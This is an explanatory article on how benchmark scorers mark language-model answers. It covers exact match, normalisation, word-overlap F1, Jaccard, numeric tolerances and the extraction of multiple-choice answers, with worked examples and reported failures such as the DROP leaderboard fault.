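# Scoring language-model answers automatically: exact match, substring containment and Jaccard overlap

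## What an automatic scorer does

A benchmark for language models is a set of questions, each stored with one or more reference answers that the benchmark's makers accept as correct. An automatic scorer is a program that compares a model's responses with those references and returns a number. Exact match checks whether the response and the reference are the same string, substring containment checks whether the reference appears anywhere in the response, and overlap measures such as the Jaccard score measure how much the two have in common. These methods compare characters and words rather than meaning, so they sometimes give a right answer no credit or a wrong answer full credit.

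### From response to score

*Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (Schwöbel, Vasist and colleagues, 2024) illustrates fmeval, Amazon's open-source evaluation library, with the question "Where is the world's largest ice sheet located today?" The question comes from NaturalQuestions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google, and its stored reference answer is "Antarctic". Suppose a model responds, "The largest ice sheet today is in the Antarctic." An automatic scorer turns that response into part of a score in four steps.

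The scorer first extracts the final answer, "the Antarctic.", from the longer response. Ordinary prose doesn't mark where an answer begins, so benchmark makers often ask for a fixed format and search for it. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, has one scorer for prompts that ask for a closing line of the form "ANSWER: X" and another that applies any search pattern the user writes (UK AISI, *Scorers*). *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of current Australian clinical policy, avoids most of the problem by having models fill in a form with named fields.

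Small choices at this step can change the score. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that run on small models, takes the first letter when a response to a multiple-choice question names more than one. *ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about several images, takes the last explicit answer and rejects any answer that names several options. If the reference is A, EffGen therefore accepts "A or C", while ASTERISM rejects it. When the search finds no answer, Inspect marks the response wrong and counts it as 0, but it records whether the response was empty or lacked the required pattern, so that a user can tell a formatting failure from a wrong answer.

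Normalisation removes differences that should not matter. The recipe in *MedLoCoMo* (2026), a benchmark of long medical dialogues, is typical. It lowercases the text, strips punctuation, drops articles and collapses repeated spaces, so "The Antarctic." and "Antarctic" both become "antarctic". For numbers, Inspect can also strip currency signs and thousands separators. What a scorer can safely discard depends on the task. Punctuation matters in program code, for example, so fmeval reports both a raw and a normalised match. Normalisation is also easy to misapply. Schwöbel and colleagues' definition removes articles before counting words, but their worked example counts "the" as a wrong word, so only half the words of "the Antarctic" are right. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, advises choosing the normalisation in advance and not adjusting it after seeing a model's mistakes.

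Comparison then yields a mark. With both sides reduced to "antarctic", exact match returns 1; on the raw strings it would have returned 0. Decimal numbers usually get some tolerance, and the width of it varies. *EMemBench* (2026), a test of agents' memory for past events, allows a relative error of 1%, while EffGen requires an absolute difference below 0.01. An answer of 251.5 to a reference of 250.0 passes under EMemBench's rule and fails under EffGen's. Where a question has several acceptable answers, EMemBench compares the response with each and keeps the highest mark. (It calls such a set of alternatives a "list", which is confusing, because any one of them earns full credit.)

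The last step is to average over the questions. If every question counts equally and the model gets 70 of 100 right, its accuracy is 70%. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, runs some benchmarks several times and averages over all the attempts, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. How the questions are grouped matters more. *JFinBench* (2026), which draws on Japanese financial certification exams, averages the scores within each exam and then averages the six exam results with equal weight. If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right on one exam and 2 of 10 on another, pooling the questions gives 84%, while averaging the two exams gives 55%.

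### Five kinds of question

The form of a question largely determines which comparison makes sense. For example, a model might be given five questions about a museum's visitor leaflet. "Is the museum open on Mondays?" is a yes/no question, with the reference "no". "Which floor holds the coins: (A) ground, (B) first or (C) second?" is multiple choice, with the reference "B". "Who designed the building?" calls for short free text, with the reference "Ines Falk". "In which languages does the museum offer audio guides?" calls for a list, with the reference "English, French, German and Polish". "What did the building cost?" is unanswerable because the leaflet gives no figure. The correct response is an abstention, meaning that the model declines to answer or says that the answer is unknown.

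Precision and recall measure how well a partly correct list matches the reference list. Precision is the fraction of the model's items that are correct, and recall is the fraction of the reference items that the model listed. If the model lists English, French and Spanish, two of its three items are correct, so precision is 2/3. The reference list has four items, so recall is 2/4, or 1/2. If the model lists all four correct languages and four wrong ones, recall rises to 1 and precision falls to 1/2. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of select-all-that-apply questions, computes precision and recall for each question and averages each across questions.

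Two common scores combine these faults into one number. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. The Jaccard score is the number of items that the answer and reference share, divided by the number of distinct items across both. Both scores also work on short answers, treating each word as an item.

| Kind of question | Usual rule | Why the rule suits it |
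|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Exact match on the extracted word | Only two answers exist, so wording cannot vary once extraction has found "yes" or "no" |
| Multiple choice | Exact match on the extracted letter | The letter stands in for the option's wording |
| Short free text | Substring containment, or exact match or word-overlap F1 after normalisation | A right name or phrase often sits inside a sentence |
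| List | Jaccard score or set F1; exact-set accuracy where only the complete list will do | Some items can be right and others wrong, and order rarely matters |
| Unanswerable | A test for abstention, using a fixed label or a set of accepted phrases | The source holds no answer text to compare with |

The pairings are only conventions. BioASQ, a yearly contest in biomedical question answering, scores yes/no questions by accuracy or by F1 averaged over the two classes, and list questions by mean F1. *From Voting to Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes the three measures BioASQ uses for questions that ask for a single fact: strict accuracy, lenient accuracy and mean reciprocal rank, which gives more credit the higher the right answer is ranked.

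A benchmark that mixes kinds of answer needs more than one row of the table. *MMLONGBENCH-DOC*, by Ma, Zang and colleagues, has 1,082 questions about 135 long PDF documents. The reference is a string for 250 of them, a whole number for 299, a decimal for 159 and a list for 151, and the other 223 have no answer in the document. Exact match would fail a list that has the right items in a different order. Substring containment would accept "15" when the reference is "5", because "15" contains the character "5". Jaccard overlap on words would score "second floor" at 1/3 against "first floor", because they share one of three distinct words. All three rules would score the correct abstention "The leaflet gives no figure" at 0, because it shares no word with the reference label "Not answerable".

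The usual remedy is to store the answer type with each question and use it to select the scoring rule. Each question in *XL-DocBench* (2026), a test on long professional documents, has its own answer format and verification rule. *Evaluating Open-Weight LLMs for Turkish Domain Documents Under Retrieval and Hardware Constraints* (2026) sets the rule for each question before any model runs: an exact value for years and counts, a small tolerance for ratios and percentages, and a set of acceptable forms for names.

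But the stored type can also be wrong. In *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, a corrected edition of Ma and colleagues' benchmark, Zhang (2026) found six questions that no response could get right under the original scorer, because the reference did not fit its declared format. For example, one reference was "21%" but was declared a whole number, which made the scorer raise an error.

In *DOCBENCH*, Zou, Yu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to grade every response instead of choosing a scoring rule. Their questions about documents call for yes/no, numerical or textual answers, and some have no answer. They argued that picking the right rule becomes hard when the scorer does not know the type of answer. GPT-4 reads the question, the reference answer and the response, then decides whether the response is right.

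### Right answers marked wrong, wrong answers marked right

A scorer produces a false negative when it marks a right answer wrong, and a false positive when it marks a wrong answer right. Zhang gives examples of false negatives from the original MMLongBench-Doc scorer, which treated 1358000 and 1,358,000 as different answers, as it did "Operating Activities" and "Operations activities". Better normalisation fixes the number but not the phrase, because the words differ.

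False positives tend to appear when someone loosens a rule to avoid false negatives. If a normalised short answer differs from the reference, the scorer in *EffGen* uses fuzzy matching and accepts anything within two single-character edits. This allows for a misspelt name, but it also accepts "Iran" for "Iraq" and "1914" for "1918", since each pair is one edit apart. Loosening a rule in this way can only turn zeros into ones, so it always risks accepting wrong answers along with right ones.

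Neither error is visible in the final average. A scorer that fails ten right answers and passes ten wrong ones reports the correct accuracy, even though twenty of its marks are wrong. If the scorer makes more errors on one model's style of writing than on another's, they can change which model ranks higher. A mistaken reference answer also produces wrong marks, but changing the scoring rule won't fix it, and Zhang had to correct references as well as replace the scorer.

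The terms also have a second meaning, which can cause confusion. When Schwöbel and colleagues compute precision and recall over words, "false positives" are words in the response that are missing from the reference, and "false negatives" are words in the reference that are missing from the response. These counts describe the model's answer, not errors in the scorer's marking.

### Sentences instead of spans

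String rules suited an earlier kind of system. Many reading-comprehension programs answered by copying a span of text from a passage, and the reference was a span that an annotator had marked in the same passage. A right answer therefore often matched the reference exactly or differed from it by a word at either end. Classifiers were even easier to score because they returned a label from a fixed set.

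A general-purpose language model returns prose for both tasks, so the label has to be extracted from it. fmeval does this by looking for any valid label in the response, so "The answer is 3." counts as 3. A model that writes "negative" where the label is 0 gets no credit, even if it classified the review correctly. Models also format their answers differently, which Zou and colleagues saw as a source of bias in traditional scoring. In some languages, such as Turkish, nouns take different endings depending on their role in the sentence, so a correct name can appear in a form that the reference does not contain.

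Benchmark makers have dealt with this in two opposite ways. Ma and colleagues let models write freely, then have GPT-4o reduce each response to a short answer before applying rules to it, because they wanted to measure document understanding rather than compliance with format instructions. But GPT-4o can misread a response, and their analysis of wrong answers includes a category for such errors. The form in *AusClinBench* needs no second model. A response is correct only if every field matches, and the form includes an explicit way to decline. But the scoring does not distinguish mistakes in filling in the form from ignorance of the policy.

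### Why string rules remain in use

A language-model grader can accept a paraphrase that nobody anticipated when writing the rules. String rules remain in use alongside it because, according to Raschka, they are reproducible, inexpensive and easy to audit.

The more questions a test has, the more computation a search pattern saves compared with a grader model. Global-MMLU-Lite, a multiple-choice test in many languages, has about 6,000 questions. Grading twenty models on it once would take about 120,000 calls to a grader model, while a search pattern can score the same responses in seconds on a laptop. Artificial Analysis uses pattern extraction for this test and uses a model to check whether open answers match the reference answer, as in HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard questions.

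A fixed rule gives the same two strings the same mark on any machine, even years later. A model grader's marks depend on which model does the grading and with what settings, and the company that runs the model may withdraw it. Zhang, who replaced the string rule in MMLongBench-Doc with a grader, fixes the grading model and its reasoning effort and asks users to report the grader with every score. A fixed rule is also easier to audit, because anyone can see why exact match returned 0 and rerun the comparison by hand.

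Many scorers combine the methods. *JFinBench* scores multiple-choice answers with a search pattern and uses a grader only when the output is malformed. Raschka bases the choice on the form of the answer. He uses a direct check where correctness has a canonical form or a test that a program can run, and a grader, calibrated against human review, where valid responses differ in content and presentation. Short free text can fit either case, since a year has one canonical form but a person's name may have several.

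## Exact match on short free-text answers

The usual rules for normalising short answers come from the evaluation script for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset that Rajpurkar and colleagues released in 2016. Its answers are spans of text from Wikipedia passages. Many later benchmarks applied these rules to questions whose answers don't come from a passage, and most problems with exact match arise from that reuse.

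### The SQuAD procedure

Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, keeps a public copy of the script for version 1.1. The script applies four operations to both the response and the reference. It first lowercases the text, then deletes every ASCII punctuation character without adding a space. Next, it replaces "a", "an" and "the" with a space wherever they appear as whole words. Finally, it splits the text at white space and rejoins the pieces with single spaces, which also trims both ends.

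| After this step | The Antarctic. | -3.5 | The The |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case | the antarctic. | -3.5 | the the |
| Delete punctuation | the antarctic | 35 | the the |
| Remove articles and surplus spaces | antarctic | 35 | (nothing) |

Once the article and full stop are removed, "The Antarctic." scores 1 on exact match against the reference "Antarctic". Word-overlap F1 splits each string into words and counts those in common. If a word repeats, its shared count is the smaller of its counts in the two strings. If the response has m words, the reference has n and they share s, then precision is s/m, recall is s/n and F1 is 2s/(m + n). In this example m, n and s are all 1, so F1 is also 1.

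The full sentence "The largest ice sheet today is in the Antarctic." does much worse. Seven words remain after normalisation and one of them is in the reference, so exact match is 0 and F1 is 2/(7 + 1), or 0.25. fmeval also reports precision and recall separately, which helps here because recall is 1 and precision is 1/7. Schwöbel and colleagues note that low precision penalises verbosity. The one-word response "Antarctica" scores 0 on both exact match and F1, because the script treats "antarctica" and "antarctic" as different words.

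That response would be marked correct if it matched a second reference. The script compares a response with every stored reference and keeps the highest exact-match score and the highest F1, which may come from different references. It then averages each score over all questions, counting a question with no response as 0.

### Where normalisation does harm

Deleting punctuation is harmless for thousands separators, but it changes the value of decimals and negative numbers. The script turns 3.5 into 35 and -5 into 5, so a response of 35 exactly matches a reference of 3.5. The blood groups O+ and O- both become "o". The script deletes only ASCII punctuation, so it removes an ordinary hyphen but keeps a typographic minus sign. If the reference is -5, typed with a hyphen, a response of −5 with a typographic minus sign fails, while 5 passes.

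Removing articles can reduce a whole answer to an empty string, as with the band name The The or blood group A. Exact match then returns 1 for the right answer, because both strings are empty, but also for a blank response. F1 returns 0 even for the right answer, because the script gives 0 whenever the two strings share no words. Initials can also be removed as articles, so "A. N. Wilson" becomes "n wilson" and "A.N. Wilson" becomes "wilson".

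These faults have little effect on SQuAD scores, because few of the answers are articles and a system that copies 3.5 from the passage won't write 35. They matter more when a model calculates the answer. One fix is to check for numbers before removing punctuation, as the scorer does for GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants that Hugging Face hosts. If the reference is a number, the scorer strips dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the response, converts it to a number and tests for equality. With a reference of 3.5, it accepts 3.50 and rejects 35. But it converts "50%" to 50, which doesn't match a reference of 0.5.

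The script also removes only English articles, so the German response "der Rhein" scores 0 on exact match against "Rhein" and 0.67 on F1. The scorer for *MLQA* (2019), a question-answering benchmark in seven languages, has a separate rule for each language and removes no articles in Hindi or Chinese. Its Arabic rule deletes the two letters of the article (ال) wherever they occur, so it also cuts the name Khalid (خالد) in two.

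Chinese puts no spaces between words, so the English scoring script treats a typical Chinese answer as a single word, and F1 can only be 0 or 1. The response 北京市 (Beijing City) scores 0 against the reference answer 北京 (Beijing). It would score 0.8 if each character counted as a word.

### The DROP fault

The order of the steps can matter as much as which steps are used. Questions in the DROP benchmark require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph, so many of the answers are numbers. When Hugging Face added DROP to a public ranking of open models, the great majority scored below 10 out of 100 on F1. For all but a few models, DROP scores also showed no relation to results on other benchmarks, which led the company to investigate.

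Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* post gives an example in which the reference was 10 and the model correctly answered "10", but then produced two line breaks and a new passage beginning "Passage: The 2011 census recorded".

1. It split the text at spaces and hyphens. A line break is neither, so "10", the line breaks and "Passage:" stayed together as one piece.
2. It deleted punctuation, which removed the colon.
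3. It tried to read each piece as a number and rewrote the successes in a standard form. The reference became "10.0", and 2011 became "2011.0". The piece containing both "10" and "Passage" was not a number, so it stayed as it was.
4. It tidied the remaining white space, which finally separated "10" from "passage".

The response now contained the word "10" and the reference was "10.0", so they had no word in common and F1 was 0. Splitting at every kind of white space in the first step would have prevented this.

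A second fault was that the test software stopped each model at the first full stop. A model about to write 12.25 got only as far as 12, so no model received credit for a decimal answer. The same rule also hurt strong models, which copied the layout of the prompt, gave the answer and then started inventing the next question. Everything up to the next full stop counted as part of the answer.

Hugging Face cut the stored responses at the first line break and scored them again. The new scores agreed well with the models' results elsewhere, but the missing decimals could not be recovered. A proper fix required rerunning more than half of the examples, so the company removed DROP from the ranking. The test software had followed the official DROP code closely, so the fault in handling numbers came from the benchmark's own scorer.

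### Why exact match rejects right answers

Even a faultless normaliser removes only superficial differences. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, classified the remaining mismatches by cause. They took 301 questions from NaturalQuestions and collected 1,490 distinct answers from 12 systems. Two people judged each answer without knowing which system wrote it, and a third settled the 202 disagreements. Exact match rejected 493 answers that the human judges accepted.

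About half of these exact-match failures (50.3%) meant the same as the reference but used different words. Aliases, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar", made up 9.3% of the total. Another 11.4% had a few words more or fewer than the reference, like "ordinary citizens" for "citizens". In 10.1%, the answer gave the reference as part of an explanation, so "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" failed against "1995". Substring containment would accept that last kind.

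Exact match also fails on more mechanical differences, such as format. Kamalloo and colleagues list "s-block" and "s block", a mismatch the SQuAD script makes worse by turning the first into "sblock". *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "September 8, 2010" and "8 September 2010". A date parser would match these, but it would need to know which country's convention applies to read 8/9/2010. *PEDANTS (Precise Evaluations of Diverse Answer Nominee Text for Skinflints)* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) reports that exact match rejected "12 noon" for "12 PM" and "Mt. Everest" for "Mount Everest".

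Differences in granularity are harder to settle, and they accounted for 15.0% of Kamalloo and colleagues' cases. They accept both "1960" and "July 4, 1960" as the date when the US flag gained its fiftieth star. Li and colleagues, who adapted their marking rules from human quiz competitions, reject "2021" when the reference for the start of Joe Biden's presidency is "Jan 20, 2021". Both policies seem defensible to me, but a scorer can apply only one. Some apparent errors in exact match therefore reflect a choice about how much detail to require.

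The remaining causes have little to do with string comparison. List-style questions made up 20.6% of the cases, including open-ended ones. One asked for an example of a US government monopoly, and the references omitted the US Postal Service, which is a good answer. About 14% of the cases came from ambiguous questions or mistaken references. So roughly a third of the rejected answers would still have been rejected with better normalisation.

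### How many right answers it loses

The size of the loss depends mostly on how closely a system's answers match the references in style. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, studied systems that copy spans from SQuAD passages. Raters saw the question, passage, reference and system's answer, and judged whether the answer could replace the reference without losing important information or adding anything misleading. They rated 55% of the pairs that failed exact match as equivalent.

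The table compares exact match with human marks. Its last column assumes that exact match accepted no wrong answers.

| Human marks from | System and questions | Exact match | Human marks | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulian and colleagues | Luke, which copies spans, on SQuAD | 89.8% | 96.8% | 7% |
| Wang and colleagues | DPR + FiD, which retrieves passages and writes a short answer, on NaturalQuestions | 59.2% | 68.9% | 14% |
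| Kamalloo and colleagues | EMDR², also retrieval-based, on NaturalQuestions | 53.2% | 73.1% | 27% |
| Kamalloo and colleagues | InstructGPT, shown 64 sample answers, on NaturalQuestions | 33.9% | 75.8% | 55% |
| Kamalloo and colleagues | InstructGPT, shown no samples, on NaturalQuestions | 12.6% | 71.4% | 82% |

The two InstructGPT rows give the clearest comparison because they describe the same OpenAI model. Giving it sample answers raised its exact-match score by 21 points but its human-judged score by only 4, so most of the apparent improvement came from the model learning to answer briefly.

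These systems are now old, but newer measurements vary just as much. Li and colleagues marked 1,688 answers from FLAN-T5 XL, a model that tends to answer briefly, and found that exact match had rejected 102 correct ones, or 6% of the total. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (Hugging Face, 2025) rescored 3,751 models on 1,324 hard mathematics problems. The old scorer already converted answers to algebra before comparing them, but it couldn't match 1/3 with 0.333333 or "k = 1" with 1. It also missed many answers that were not given in a prescribed closing sentence. A better parser credited models with 61 more problems on average, a gain of 4.66 points. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because these models usually put the final answer in a box notation that the old scorer could not extract. Applying the average correction to their old scores would therefore have given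 badly wrong results.

### Alias lists

The simplest remedy for a missing name is to add more names to the list of accepted answers. Wang and colleagues point out that Lionel Messi is also called "Lionel Andrés Messi", "Leo Messi" and "Messi", none of which exactly matches "Lionel Messi". If the list includes all four names, an answer that gives any one of them scores 1.

Bulian and colleagues measured how much extra reference answers raise scores on SQuAD, whose development set has three per question on average. Scoring the same answers against all the references instead of one raised F1 by about 7.5 points for each of three systems. Two benchmarks with different numbers of references are therefore hard to compare, even if they use the same scoring script.

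Some benchmark makers write references as search patterns, which can cover several forms of an answer. Kamalloo and colleagues tested this on 444 older questions from CuratedTREC. Human scores averaged 9.9 points above the pattern-based scores, compared with 24 points above exact match on NaturalQuestions. The two comparisons used different questions and sets of systems, so the patterns may not be the only reason the gap is smaller.

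Knowledge bases can supply aliases automatically, but as Kamalloo and colleagues note, they rarely have entries for numbers or common phrases. An alias can also be too broad for the question. "Roosevelt" is a common name for Theodore Roosevelt, but it doesn't answer a question about which President Roosevelt created a particular national park.

### What word-overlap F1 gets wrong

Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit, which reduces some of these failures. The two versions of the September 2010 date contain the same three words in a different order, so F1 is 1. But F1 doesn't account for which words matter. In the next table, exact match scores every response 0, and F1 scores wrong answers highest.

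| Reference | Response | Right? | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona beat Madrid | Madrid beat Barcelona | No | 1.00 |
| P is not equal to NP | P is equal to NP | No | 0.91 |
| NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | No | 0.83 |
| infrequent rain | rain | No | 0.67 |
| Joe Biden | Joseph Biden | Yes | 0.50 |
| Joe Biden | John Biden | No | 0.50 |
| Napoleon's | Napoleon | Yes | 0.00 |
| 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | Yes | 0.00 |
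| Peking | Jicheng | Yes | 0.00 |

The third and fourth rows, and the rows about Napoleon and sea levels, come from Bulian and colleagues. The last row comes from Kamalloo and colleagues and shows a former name of Beijing that was missing from the reference answers. A negation lowers the score only slightly because "not" is one word among several. An alias that shares no words with the reference scores zero, even if it is well known.

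A higher F1 does not reliably mean a better answer. Bulian and colleagues found a similar ratio of equivalent to non-equivalent answers across the non-zero scores, so an answer scoring 0.6 was about as likely to be equivalent to the reference as one scoring 0.3. Marking answers right or wrong by F1 also requires a cut-off, and the results depend on where it is set. In Li and colleagues' data, F1 agreed with human marks on 82% of answers at a cut-off of 0.3, 96% at 0.5 and 94% at 0.7. On Bulian and colleagues' test pairs, a cut-off of 0.5 agreed with the raters only 76% of the time, partly because those pairs exclude exact matches, which are the easy cases.

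"Joseph Biden" and "John Biden" both score 0.5, so no single cut-off can separate them. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier that also uses the type of question and the words themselves, so it can accept more variation in names than in dates.

### Near misses and tolerances in numbers

F1 usually gives no partial credit for a numerical answer, because the answer is one word and the score is 0 or 1, as with exact match. Abbood, Meng and Collier (2025), in *Time to Revisit Exact Match*, illustrate the problem with two questions. The first asks how many hours before a halothane anaesthetic a patient should stop taking levodopa, a drug for Parkinson's disease, and the reference answer is 8. The second asks for the time difference between two people, and the reference answer is 3 hours. Model A answers 8 and 5, while model B answers 24 and 3. Both score 50%, although A's error is 2 hours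 and B's is 16.

Abbood and colleagues built TempAnswerQA to measure such differences, using 3,434 existing questions whose answers are dates or durations. One of their measures, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE), divides |x − y| by |x| + |y| for a response x and a reference y, expresses the result as a percentage and averages over the questions. It ranges from 0% (perfect) to 100%. Model A gets 12.5% and model B gets 25%.

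Answers that score 0 can differ widely in how wrong they are. Asked how many days the Ingenuity helicopter took to reach Mars, Llama-3.3-70B made an arithmetic error and answered 0.057, while the reference was 418. That answer has an error of almost 100% on this measure and 417 would have an error of about 0.1%, but exact match gives both 0.

Percentage error is misleading for calendar years. Qwen2.5-7B put Jenson Button's first Formula One championship in 2018 instead of 2009. Nine years is only 0.2% of the sum of 2018 and 2009, but it is a long time in a racing career. Abbood and colleagues therefore also use the mean absolute scaled error, which divides a mistake by the typical spread of reference answers of the same kind. The Button answer has a scaled error of 5.12, where 1 is a typical deviation.

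A tolerance is a simpler change, because each answer is still marked right or wrong. An absolute tolerance accepts x if |x − y| is at most a fixed amount, and a relative tolerance accepts it if |x − y| is at most a fixed fraction of |y|. A relative tolerance of 1% is reasonable for a company's revenue, but for the year 2009 it accepts anything from 1989 to 2029. If the reference is 0, a relative tolerance accepts only 0. An absolute tolerance of 0.01 is strict for a revenue figure but far too loose for a probability of 0.004, where it would accept 0.

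Off-by-one answers show why the tolerance should depend on the question. They were the most common error in TempAnswerQA, making up 49% of the errors on questions about Wikipedia tables and 12% on those from a synthetic test. Some may not be mistakes, because when a table gives only a person's year of birth, two ages a year apart can both be correct. A tolerance of one year is fair there. Others come from miscounting, such as including both the first and last day of an interval when the question excludes one. A tolerance of 1 would accept those too, and the two cases can't be distinguished by the number alone.

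## Exact accuracy on yes/no and multiple-choice questions

Exact match suits questions with a closed set of answers. A question with options A to D has four possible answers and a yes/no question has two, so the chosen option can't partly match the reference, and there are none of the aliases, date formats and differences in detail that complicate the scoring of short free-text answers. Exact match also works for questions with several correct options if only the complete set of letters earns credit, as in the video benchmark by Tan, Qi and colleagues (2026).

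*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) describes multiple-choice questions as easier in principle to evaluate than open-ended ones. In practice, the difficulty lies in first working out which option the model chose. A scorer can compare the probabilities the model gives the options, search the written response for a pattern such as "Answer: B", or force the response into a fixed format.

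### Reading the option probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it knows. Before the model writes anything, a scorer can look up the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and choose the letter with the highest. This method always yields a choice, and it also suited older models. *Look at the Text* (2024) points out that base models such as GPT-3 followed instructions poorly, which made their free text hard to interpret.

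Small differences in what the scorer compares can greatly change the result. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* investigated why LLaMA-65B scored much lower on the company's public ranking than in the paper that introduced the model. The test, MMLU, has four-option questions in 57 subjects, and three commonly used programs scored it differently.

- The original MMLU code compares the probabilities of the four letters and ignores everything else.
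- HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite, takes the most probable token of all. In Hugging Face's illustration that token is "Zygote", so the model gets 0, although the right letter is ahead of the other three and the original code gives it 1.
- The Evaluation Harness, from the non-profit EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of whole answers, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch". It added up the logarithms of the token probabilities, which puts long options at a disadvantage unless the scorer divides by the number of tokens.

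| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

The first two methods agree closely, probably because every prompt included five solved examples that showed the model how to reply with a letter. Comparing whole answers lowered LLaMA-65B's score by 15 points, raised Falcon-7B's by almost 10 and put Falcon-40B in first place. The prompts also differed slightly in wording, so the method of comparison may not explain all of these changes. EleutherAI's contributors later changed the Harness to match the original code.

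Models trained for conversation may begin with "Sure" or refuse to answer, which can make the first token a poor guide to the option they choose. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable letter at the first token with the option the model then chose in writing. On MMLU, the two differed for 51.4% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers and 9.0% of Mixtral's. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by its written answer.

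Two scoring methods can give similar accuracy but different answers. For Mistral-7B v0.1, the answers differed on 15.1% of questions, yet the accuracies were 51.2% and 52.0%. First-token scoring also hides refusals. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, but first-token scoring still assigned it answers.

Instructions help only partly. On survey questions, Wang and colleagues found that telling a model to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six models. Showing the model a sample question that ended in "Answer: C" worked less well than the instruction for five of the six. With the sample, first-token scoring picked C for Llama-2-70B-Chat about 85% of the time, compared with 32% with the instruction.

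Newer models can fail in the same way. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models prompts containing a short note and a multiple-choice question that ended with a request for A, B, C or D. The models then had to estimate how many of 100 readers with the same note would answer correctly, replying only with 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. On 118 of 120 such prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable next token was a letter, because the model had started to answer the quoted question. In one case, "A" had a probability of almost 1, while the five numbers had a combined probability of about five in a trillion. The scorer rescaled those five probabilities to add up to 1 and returned a forecast that looked normal.

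Guo and colleagues suggest adding up the options' probabilities before rescaling them. If the total is below one half, the model will probably begin its reply with something other than one of the options. One fix is to write the start of the reply for the model, here "Out of 100 such readers, about", so that a number comes next. This raised the median total above one half on all nine models they tested. For three Qwen3 models, the probability that a forecast ranked a reader's success above a failure also rose on average, from 0.49, which is no better than chance, to 0.62.

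A low total is a warning, but the score may still be useful. lm-polygraph, a library for measuring models' confidence, asks a model whether its own answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False" and then reads the probability of the word "True". On trivia questions, Qwen3 models were nearly always about to write "(A" or "(B" instead, and the probability of "True" did worse than chance. Comparing "True" with "False" at the same position worked well, with a ranking score of 0.86, even though the two words typically held less than a ten-millionth of the probability. A low-probability score therefore has to be tested on answers known to be right or wrong to find out whether it is useful.

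Spaces can also affect the score, because some tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, treat "B" and " B" as different tokens, and a scorer may look up the wrong one. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which such details changed accuracy by up to 11%.

### Searching the written response

Reading the text avoids these problems but requires a search pattern. NVIDIA's *Scoring*, the documentation for its evaluation tool, gives a pattern for ten-option questions. It matches the word "answer", a colon and then any letter from A to J, in upper or lower case. The evaluation code for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, tries several patterns in turn. According to *ABCD* (2026), a study of bias in multiple-choice tests, the code first looks for a phrase such as "answer is B". If no earlier pattern matches, it takes the last capital letter from A to J that stands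 alone.

Both rules fail on ordinary responses. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers ten cities, including Sydney (A), Canberra (B) and Melbourne (C). The table shows the result of applying each rule on its own, assuming that the first rule stops at its first match.

| Response | Model's choice | Letter after "Answer:" | Last stand-alone letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer: Canberra | B | C | None |
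| Answer: \*\*B\*\* | B | None | B |
| The answer is B. Sydney (A) is larger. | B | None | A |
| Answer: B. I ruled out Sydney first. | B | B | I |
| Answer: A. No, that is the largest city. Answer: B | B | A | B |
| Answer: B or C | Unclear | B | C |
| Answer: C, Canberra | Unclear | C | C |
| I can't help with that. | None | None | I |

In the first row, the model gives the option's text instead of its letter, and the pattern matches the C in "Canberra", so the answer is scored as Melbourne. Requiring the letter to stand alone would prevent that error, but the scorer would then also need to compare the response with the text of the options. The asterisks in the second row are ordinary bold formatting. The last-letter rule does badly when a model explains why the other options are wrong, and it counts the pronoun "I" as the ninth option.

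Taking the last match instead of the first helps when a model corrects itself. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) uses the last occurrence of "answer is", and passes the response to a language model if the phrase is missing. Pattern matching can't determine the final answer when a response says "B or C". *xFinder* (2024), which trains a model to extract answers, labels a response "No valid answer" when it can't identify a single sentence that gives the final answer.

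Scoring a yes/no question by the first word of the response can give the wrong result. For example, if the question is "Is the museum open on Mondays?" and the reference is "no", the response "Yes, it's closed on Mondays" is correct but would be marked wrong, while "No problem! It's open on Mondays" is wrong but would be marked correct. Searching the whole response for "no" also produces false matches. Requiring a final line of "Answer: yes" or "Answer: no" prevents most of these errors, but the model may still give a qualified answer such as "Yes, but only on public holidays". If there really is an exception for holidays, it is better to rewrite the question so that it has one answer.

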